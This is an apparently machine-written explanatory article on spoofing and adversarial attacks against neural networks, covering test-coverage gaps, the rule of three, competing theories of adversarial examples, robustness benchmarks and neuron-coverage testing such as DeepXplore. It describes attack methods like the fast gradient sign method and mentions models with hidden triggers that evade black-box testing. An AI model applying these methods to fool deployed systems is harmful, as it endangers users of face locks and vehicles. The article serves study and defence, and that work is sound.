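# How spoofing attacks on neural networks exploit gaps in test coverage

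## What testing a neural network shows, and what an attacker can choose

A spoofing attack gives a system a false or altered input that the system mistakes for something else. For example, a thief holds a mask up to the camera of a stolen phone, or a vandal puts stickers on a stop sign and a car's software classifies it as a speed limit sign. Many of the systems open to such attacks now run on neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nobody can tell by inspecting a large network what it will do with every input, so developers, buyers and regulators mostly judge it by its results on a set of test inputs. That set is finite and chosen in advance, so an attacker may later use a kind of input that nobody tested.

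### Networks, inputs and errors

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers, passes them through layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, and returns another list of numbers, which the surrounding software interprets as an answer such as "cat", "turn left" or "this is the owner's face". Adjustable numbers called parameters determine which output each input produces. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly match the right answers on a collection of examples called the training set. The trained function then returns an output for every input of the right size, even if the input is unlike anything in the training set or makes no sense.

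A network's input space is the set of all inputs it could be given, and it is enormous even for toy problems. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, describes a collection of 60,000 colour pictures that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high and belongs to one of ten classes, such as airplane, frog or truck. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Each value is one byte, which has 256 possible levels. There are therefore 256^3072 possible pictures, or about 10^7398, and the test set contains 10,000 of them.

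Nearly all of those 10^7398 pictures look like television static, which developers don't need a network to classify. Developers care about the test distribution, the source of their test inputs, which they intend to resemble the inputs of ordinary use. For CIFAR-10, the source is small photographs of ten kinds of thing. The 10,000 test pictures are a random sample from it, with 1,000 from each class, and the other 50,000 pictures form the training set. Krizhevsky and colleagues report an early baseline network that misclassified 11% of the test pictures.

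A network's error set is larger than the errors on such a list, because it includes every input on which the network gives the wrong answer, whether or not anyone has found it. This set is not precisely defined for a photo sorter, since some inputs, such as a picture of static, have no right label. But a face lock has a right answer for every input, because anything other than the owner's live face, including static, should leave the phone locked. A face lock can therefore be wrong almost anywhere in its input space.

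An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Many papers use the term more narrowly, for a correctly classified picture that has been altered too slightly for people to notice. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, prefers the broad meaning in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. His example is his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". His family could tell that it was fruit and guessed apple. He also counts inputs that fail to fool the model, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

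A spoofing attack usually has to produce a particular wrong output. Goodfellow points out that to get an intruder into a secure building, a face recognition system must identify the intruder as someone with access, not just as the wrong person. Much of the research on such attacks uses the term "evasion", as does *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The term covers attacks that supply adversarial examples to a finished model, as opposed to attacks that corrupt its training.

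### What a clean test result supports

Suppose that testers draw n inputs independently from the test distribution and the network gets every one right. Let p be the probability that a random draw lands in the error set. The chance of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A large p would make such a run very unlikely, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance has fallen to 5%:

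(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged it on surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single complication. A surgeon with no complications in 300 operations can claim, at 95% confidence, a complication rate of no more than 1%. (They recommend the approximation for n above 30.)

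For a network that passes all 10,000 tests, the bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, the lowest that a test set of that size can support. Real networks usually fail some tests. One that fails 100 of the 10,000 has a failure rate of about 1% on the test distribution, give or take 0.2 percentage points.

This result is solid and probably enough for a photo album, but it limits only the total probability of failure and doesn't show where the failures lie. The network could always fail in a region of the input space that has a probability of 10^-12 under the test distribution. A billion random draws would have about a one in a thousand chance of hitting that region. Testers would need three trillion draws without a failure to bring the 95% bound down to 10^-12.

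In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) found regions of this sort in practice. They took a small network with six inputs that classifies the paths of two cars as colliding or not, and listed 500 properties it should have, each over a stated range of inputs. The network was small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated region. Verification showed that 328 properties held throughout their ranges and 172 failed for at least one input. They then checked each property with ten billion random draws, which found no failures for 8 of the 172 faulty properties. The rule of three correctly puts the failure rate for each of those 8 below 3 in ten billion, but that bound doesn't rule out failures.

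Their own method found a failure for all 172, with far fewer samples. It scores every input by how close it comes to violating the property. A run starts with 10,000 random inputs, keeps the tenth that come closest, and copies these until there are 10,000 again. It then moves the copies in small random steps, rejecting any step that would undo the progress so far, and repeats the cycle with a stricter threshold. A typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for the ten billion purely random draws. Webb and colleagues built the method to estimate how often rare failures occur by chance. They warn against relying on it when there is an effective adversary, because the one input the adversary needs may be in a region too improbable for even their search to find. Still, the comparison shows how much a little feedback helps anyone looking for an error.

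### The attacker does not draw at random

The 3/n bound assumes, as most of machine learning does, that all inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Goodfellow observes that attackers break both parts of this assumption. They can send unusual inputs that the test distribution would hardly ever produce, and they can look for one input that causes a mistake and send it every time. If a network fails on 3 in 10,000 ordinary inputs, an attacker who has found one of the failing inputs and can reproduce it exactly succeeds on every attempt.

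A threat model is a statement of what an attacker is assumed to know, control and want. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Many "gray-box" cases fall in between. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

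*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of control that attackers can have over the input. At the strict end, the attacker receives an ordinary input and may make only changes that no person could detect. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has more freedom, because the picture must get past an automatic copyright filter but viewers will tolerate cropping or a strange border. A banned person trying to walk past a face recognition camera and a few guards can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Spammers can write whatever they like as long as the advertisement gets through. A thief alone with a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

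Most research on defences at the time assumed that attackers could make only tiny changes to an input, or something close to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face that limit and could not find a compelling one. They give the example of a stop sign. Altering one subtly takes skill and may not fool the car in question, whereas anyone can knock the sign over. Tests with tiny changes still have some value, because a model that fails them has a fault that some attackers could use. But a good result on them covers only a small part of what an attacker who isn't limited to tiny changes can try.

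### A lower bound where security needs an upper bound

In a 2017 blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot point out that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs on which a model fails. Testers who find n such inputs know that at least n exist. For security, they would need to be reasonably confident that at most n exist, and testing cannot give them that because an attacker can send inputs that were not tested. Goodfellow and Papernot cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark about software in general, that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

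This is consistent with the rule of three, an upper bound that does come from testing, because the two bounds concern different quantities. The rule's 3/n limits how often random draws from the test distribution fail, while the lower bound in Goodfellow and Papernot counts failing inputs among everything an attacker might send. A network can fail on fewer than 3 in 10,000 ordinary photographs and still fail on more inputs than anyone could list.

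Developers therefore have to decide whether to test a system or verify it, and on which inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot use "verification" to mean a convincing case that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions, including untested ones. Machine learning developers have traditionally relied on testing with naturally occurring inputs. Verification on natural inputs is also possible in a sense, since statistical learning theory provides guarantees about error rates on future draws from the same source, but these guarantees are often so conservative that engineers ignore them. Testing on crafted inputs was enough to expose the flaws of the models in use in 2017. Goodfellow and Papernot argue that security calls for verification on crafted inputs, and for that developers must first specify which inputs the model is supposed to handle correctly. That set is much larger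 than the usual test set, and nobody knows how to specify it for photographs of the real world.

Running attacks during testing narrows the problem, but the result is still an average over the test distribution. To compute the standard robustness score, as Gilmer and colleagues describe it, testers run an attack program on random inputs from that distribution and report how often the model errs. The program finds only an approximately worst change to each input, so a better program may make the model err more often. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy under attack, where the attacker may shift each colour value by up to 4 of its 255 steps. That figure gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack, which are the ones an attacker would want.

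Test-based assurance, meaning confidence in a system's safety or security because it has passed tests, still has value. Vassilev and colleagues accept that there are theoretical limits on what defences can achieve, but they recommend adversarial testing before release because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack take more resources than most attackers will spend. They add that organisations with a lot at stake may need other measures too. This seems right for a phone lock, where a thief may give up. It is less reassuring where an attacker needs to succeed only once, or can sell a working method to others.

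### Three ways to leave a gap

Test coverage measures how much of a system's inputs or internal behaviour a set of tests has exercised. An untested region is a part of the input space that contains no test input, so the tests give no direct evidence about it. These regions arise in different ways and need different remedies.

Some gaps in test coverage lie between tested inputs. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can move by at most 4 steps up or down. Each value then has nine possible settings (fewer if it is already near black or full brightness), which gives up to 9^3072 pictures, or about 10^2931. They all look much the same to a person, but an image classifier that labels the original correctly can still get others wrong. More sampling would cover only a tiny fraction of them, though for some networks a proof can cover the whole region at once.

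Other untested regions contain inputs unlike anything in the test. In CIFAR-10, for example, the class "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, the class "truck" covers only big trucks, and Krizhevsky and colleagues note that neither includes pickup trucks. A network trained on the ten classes will still give a photograph of a pickup one of the ten labels, and nobody can predict which one from the network's test score. Testers can close this kind of gap by widening the test distribution, provided they notice what is missing.

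The inputs that tests miss may also be common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that test inputs rarely satisfy. If one test input in a million satisfies the condition, but one input in a hundred does after release, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including such an input, while users will send them regularly. The paper proves that testers who only send inputs and observe outputs cannot rule out such behaviour in the worst case. Its proofs use purpose-built models with cryptographically hidden triggers, so they show that the behaviour is possible but don't establish how common it is in ordinary networks.

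Finally, a whole type of attack may be missing from the test plan. Testers of a face lock might try thousands of printed photographs and never a mask. Neither more photographs nor a more careful count of errors will reveal a weakness to masks, so someone has to think of testing them. In research the omission is often subtler. Goodfellow and Papernot mention that a model that withstands the fast gradient sign method, a quick one-step way of altering an image, may fail against slower methods that search harder. The inputs these methods find can be very close to tested ones, so an input can be missed both because it falls between tests and because nobody tried the attack that produces it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a defence is only as good as its performance against attacks that nobody foresaw, and new defences often look very strong until such an attack appears.

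### Gaps in training and gaps in testing

A gap in the training set affects what a neural network does, while a gap in the test set affects what people know about it. If a developer trains a face lock on pictures of masks, labelled as forgeries, but tests it only on photographs, the lock may well resist masks, but nobody will have evidence that it does. If the test set includes masks and the training set doesn't, the lock may accept masks, but the developer will find out.

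Training and test sets tend to have the same gaps because developers usually draw both from one collection. CIFAR-10, for example, has no pickup trucks in either set, so a network trained on it is unprepared for them, and this weakness doesn't lower its test score.

An untested region may contain no errors. Networks are useful because they often give right answers on inputs that were not in their training data. For example, the baseline network with the 11% error rate got 89% of its test pictures right, and none of those had been in its training set. An untested region is therefore not grounds for criticizing a model until someone tests inputs from that region and finds errors.

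Testing a region also does not repair it. Finding an error leaves the network's parameters unchanged, so the developer still has to change the model or the system around it. One common change is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attack inputs with the correct answers so that it resists them. Goodfellow thinks this usually works if the attacker has to commit to a method first and the defender can train on the results. It is much harder when the defender goes first and the attacker adapts, as is normal for a product on the market. Retraining produces a new function with its own error set, so the developer has to rerun the old tests as well.

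## Image classifiers: errors close to images the model gets right

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that for every picture they tried, there was a nearby one that looked identical but that the network got wrong. The result prompted a large body of research, and researchers still disagree about the cause. The disagreement matters for testing because the proposed explanations differ on whether a bigger test set or more training data would help.

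### The 2013 experiment

Szegedy and colleagues studied networks of very different sizes. The small ones classified handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, each a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale scan. AlexNet, a much larger network, classified ImageNet photographs. The largest network had about a billion parameters and had learned from roughly ten million YouTube images. The researchers trained a simple car detector on top of it.

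"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search, for each picture, for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. Finding the true minimum is hard, so the search used a standard optimisation program to approximate it. It succeeded for every picture. For AlexNet, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. People could not see the difference, but AlexNet labelled the altered pictures of a school bus and a temple as ostriches.

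One of the digit networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, classified every training image correctly and misclassified only 1.64% of the test images. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors, and noise five times as large caused errors on 5% of the images. In another comparison, with so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%. Anyone who had tested these networks with random noise would have thought them very stable.

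The altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, so the errors were not just accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and trained a network on each half. Images altered to fool the first network produced an error rate of 5.9% in the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the alterations to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

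"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) asks how a network that does well on new images can be confused by images that look just like them. It suggests, only as a possibility, that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so densely spread that there is one near virtually every test image, much as there are rational numbers near every number. Szegedy et al. said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

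### A classifier that errs only on rational numbers

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative. It gives the right answer for every irrational number and the wrong answer for every rational one. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier would pass however many random tests it was given. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number, so an attacker can always cause an error with as small a change as they like.

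They object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks but gave no mechanism. The comparison with the rational numbers also has a mathematical problem. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so if it clearly scores a wrong label highest for one picture, it also scores that label highest for all pictures within some small distance. Its errors therefore take up some volume, whereas the rational numbers take up none. That volume may be far too small for random tests to hit, but a directed search can still find it.

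### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the rational-number picture and put the blame on networks being too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the score moves by

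ε × m × n

The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equally large, a random change typically moves the score by only ε × m × √n, where ε is the size of the change to each value, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the attacker's change then moves the score about 55 times as far as a random one.

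Designers tend to build neural networks from components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. If this near-linearity causes the errors, changing an image by a single step in the direction that most increases the network's error should be enough to fool it. The fast gradient sign method, which takes this step, caused error rates of 89.4% in an MNIST network and about 87% in a CIFAR-10 network. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image further in the same direction and found errors over long continuous stretches instead of in tiny pockets. They argued that different networks fail on the same images because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights.

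If this explanation is right, testers gain little from adding ordinary images or random noise, and should test in the direction an attacker would choose. The same applies to training data. Adversarial training with the one-step method cut the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

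Tanay and Griffin found the argument about dimensions unconvincing because a linear classifier's ordinary score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio between that score and the change an attack makes to it stays the same. They enlarged pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels on a side, and the changes needed to fool a linear classifier remained just as visible. They also created two classes of image with random noise in the left half. The right half was solid black in one class and solid white in the other. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half, so its answer could be changed only by noticeably repainting that half.

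Later evidence also counts against the linear account. A network built from common components divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear in the attack's direction than in random directions. The one-step attack works, but its success doesn't show that linearity is the underlying cause.

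### A boundary that leans towards the data

In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pictures. Training produces a boundary that separates the classes on this sheet and also extends beyond it, where the boundary's angle has almost no effect on the test score. If the boundary tilts until it is nearly parallel to the sheet, every image is a short distance from the boundary, in a direction in which real images hardly vary.

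They worked this out for linear classifiers. If the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. That would be about 20 images in a test set of 10,000, and some of those changes might be corrections. The tilted classifier would score about as well on the test set as the original but be far easier to fool.

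More test images from the same source would not expose the tilt, since they lie on the same sheet. More training images would help only if they varied in the neglected directions. Tanay and Griffin's remedy was regularisation, a penalty during training that discourages extreme solutions. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a suitable amount of it prevented the strongest adversarial examples. Regularisation is less promising for deep networks, since Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that several generic forms of it did not make networks significantly less vulnerable.

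### Useful patterns that people ignore

Both of these accounts treat adversarial examples as a defect in what the network has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the network may have learned something true about the data. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from a picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will pick up faint patterns that predict the label well, even if people can't see them and a small change can reverse them.

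To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on the unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% of the test pictures right when the wrong classes were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It should have learned nothing useful if the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network. It still got 43.7% right in a harder version, in which every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

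They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier, which is strong evidence that the data themselves contribute to the problem. A larger test set of the same kind therefore could not reveal the weakness, because the fragile patterns are present in those pictures too and raise the score. More training data from the same source would presumably teach the network to use these patterns better.

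Ilyas and colleagues noted that adversarial examples may also have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that don't rely on such features and seem to be blind spots specific to one set of weights. The line between visible and invisible patterns is not sharp. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some fragile features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are linked to features people recognise.

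### Ordinary errors in many dimensions

Another possibility is that errors lie close to correctly classified images because, in a space with many dimensions, almost every point is near an error even when errors are very rare. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied this with an artificial task in which the right answer is always known. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the network has to classify which sphere the point is on.

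A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. By the rule of three, its error rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million. Yet a directed search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness doesn't depend on the type of network. For any classifier with a given error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error has an upper limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. At an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is roughly 0.1. Moving the errors beyond this limit requires making fewer of them, which more data can achieve on this task, at least with a suitable design. A simpler network well matched to the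 task learned a perfect solution when it was constantly given new training points. When trained on only a million points, it passed 20 million random tests, but a search could still find errors.

For the real images in MNIST, the same paper constructs a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A low error rate on clean digits therefore doesn't require errors to be this close.

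### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, instead studied the errors classifiers make on noisy copies of an image. Suppose a linear classifier gets a clean image right, and let d be the distance from that image to the flat boundary beyond which the classifier's answer is wrong. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Suppose also that each pixel value receives independent random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

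Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The noisy copy is misclassified if this part exceeds d. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the error rate μ in noise is

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

Solving for d gives their formula:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

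For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer because it has a component in every dimension. Its typical length is σ√n, which for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.1 × 55.4, or 5.54. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 0.23 moves each colour value by about one step out of 255, while the noise typically moves each value by about 25.

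Reducing the error rate helps surprisingly little. If only one noisy copy in a million fails, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −4.75 and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.48. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million therefore only doubles the distance. By the rule of three, testers would need three million copies, all correctly classified, to confirm the lower rate.

The formula is exact only for a flat boundary. For errors of any shape, Ford and colleagues use a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It implies that if a fraction μ of the noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The distance equals this limit when the boundary is flat. In the example, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the classifier.

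The theorem doesn't prove that the clean picture is close to an error. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean picture and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of the noisy copies would then fall outside that distance and most of the others would be just inside it, close to an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture would be 5.71 away from the nearest error. The theorem also doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors on noisy copies.

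Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks resemble the flat case. For each test picture, they estimated the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a multi-step attack to look for the nearest error. For most pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the formula put the nearest "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found another error at only 0.024. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the prediction, with errors further away than the formula gives. An adversarially trained MNIST network did not follow the pattern at all, since it resisted small changes better but did no better in noise.

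Ordinary testing has a larger role in this account than in the others. Testers can measure errors in noise by random sampling, and a high error rate means there are probably errors close to the clean images too. But removing those errors is difficult. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy pictures until it got 99.9% of them right, and it still failed on 22.5% of new pictures with the same noise. Making a network better at handling one kind of change can also make it worse at handling another. On pictures with severely altered contrast, their adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

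The competing explanations partly overlap. For example, a nearly flat boundary could lie close to the data partly because the model relies on fragile features. The idea that the errors occupy isolated, infinitely fine pockets has the least support. Under any of the remaining explanations, a larger sample of ordinary test images probably wouldn't expose the problem.

### How robust the best classifiers are now

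RobustBench, the standard scoreboard, tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the scoreboard with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model in each category as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test set | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
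|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 steps per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | total distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 steps per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 steps per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

In the first row, the gap between 93.6% and 75.28% is the share of test pictures, about 18%, that the model gets right but AutoAttack can turn into errors. The robust models were also less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the category. Progress on the scoreboard has been slow, and its newest model dates from 2024.

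Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more data and computing power would close the gap. Their best CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million artificial images, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set, and reached 74% accuracy under attack, up from the previous record of 71%. They predicted from smaller training runs that this accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

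In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that people were also only about 90% accurate on the attacked pictures, because the attack had altered about a tenth of them so that they no longer looked like what their labels said. The benchmark therefore counted some reasonable answers as errors. But a model with 75% accuracy would have to improve a lot before these pictures became its main problem.

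These scores apply to one kind of change at a time. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field combined with a testing tool, cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of these for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

The scoreboard's figures also cover only image classifiers, not multimodal models, which take in text as well as pictures. For agents built on multimodal models, *Auto-ART* cites research that found systematic weaknesses in how they match words to parts of an image and in how they use software tools when someone has altered the input. Bartoldson and colleagues thought the lack of a strong defence even for CIFAR-10 was a bad sign for larger models, where adversarial training would multiply an already very high cost.

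## Two attempts to measure coverage: neurons activated and input conditions combined

A test score doesn't show which parts of a network's input space the tests reached. Programmers address a similar problem in ordinary software by measuring coverage, using a tool that records what the tests exercised and reports what they missed. Researchers have tried to measure coverage for neural networks in two ways. Some count the neurons that the tests activate, while others count the combinations of input conditions, such as rain at night, that the tests include.

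### Code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs at least once during testing. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes versions ranging from statement coverage, which counts individual instructions, to path coverage, which counts whole routes through the program.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails only when its input is one particular 32-bit number. A random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting that number. But the faulty instruction sits in its own branch, so a coverage report would show that it had never run. The programmer can then read the branch's condition and write a test that meets it.

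A neural network has almost no branches of this kind. In *testing DNN*, a set of slides hosted by the University of Liverpool, the code for one neuron is a loop that adds up weighted inputs, followed by an if-statement that returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The computer runs the same few lines for every neuron and every input. The network stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are data, so a code coverage report leaves them out. When Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, they reached 100% code coverage on every network.

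### Counting activated neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. An input activates a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a chosen threshold, and a set of tests covers the neuron if at least one of them activates it:

neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / total number of neurons

Suppose a network has four neurons and two tests produce these outputs:

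| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Test B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, test A activates neuron 1 and test B activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. With a threshold of 0 it is 75%, and with a threshold of 0.85 it is 25%. A third test that brought neuron 2 to 0.7 would raise coverage at the 0.5 threshold to 75%, whether or not the network gave the right answer.

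Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured neuron coverage in eight networks after rescaling each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. Unaltered test images covered an average of 86% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2 and 1% at 0.75.

Neuron coverage also doesn't measure which neurons are active together. Four neurons have 16 possible on/off patterns, but two tests can be enough to activate each neuron at least once. LeNet-5, a digit classifier that Pei and colleagues studied, has 268 neurons and therefore up to 2^268 patterns, or about 10^80. Many of those patterns are probably impossible to produce with any input, but if every neuron can be activated, complete neuron coverage would take at most 268 tests.

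### DeepXplore's search for disagreements

The program DeepXplore generates tests meant to raise neuron coverage and expose errors at the same time. Pei and colleagues tried it on three networks for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, labelling ImageNet photographs, steering a car from camera pictures, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps.

A generated test is of little use without a known correct answer, and labelling inputs by hand is slow. DeepXplore avoids hand labelling by comparing the outputs of networks that do the same job. If two steering networks turn left and a third turns right on the same input, at least one of them is probably wrong.

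The search starts from an ordinary input that all three networks put in the same class, c. It picks one of the networks at random, and a neuron that no test has activated yet. It then changes the input in small steps to increase

(the other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's score for c) + λ₂ × (the neuron's output)

The score terms push the chosen network to give a different answer from the others, while the last term raises coverage. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Each step must keep the input realistic. For example, the program may only brighten or darken a picture, or add small black rectangles that resemble dirt on a lens.

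From 2,000 starting inputs per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. One steering network correctly turned left on a picture of a road but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. Adding 100 of DeepXplore's new inputs to the training data of three networks that classify digits improved accuracy by 1–3% more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images.

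These networks had good test scores, so the errors were worth finding. It is less clear that neuron coverage helped find them. The full test set of 10,000 PDF files already activated every neuron in the three PDF networks, so a coverage report would have shown no gaps. DeepXplore still found 1,103, 789 and 1,253 disagreements by starting from files in that set.

Pei and colleagues also ran the search on digits without the coverage term, and it found more disagreements (871, 789 and 734 in three runs) than with the term (776, 680 and 658). They preferred the smaller sets because these were more diverse. But they measured diversity by how far the new pictures were from their starting pictures, so a higher figure may only mean that the search altered the pictures more.

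Comparing networks also misses some errors. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network can fool others too. If all three networks make the same mistake, DeepXplore finds no disagreement and so does not detect the mistake.

### Finer divisions, surprise and variance

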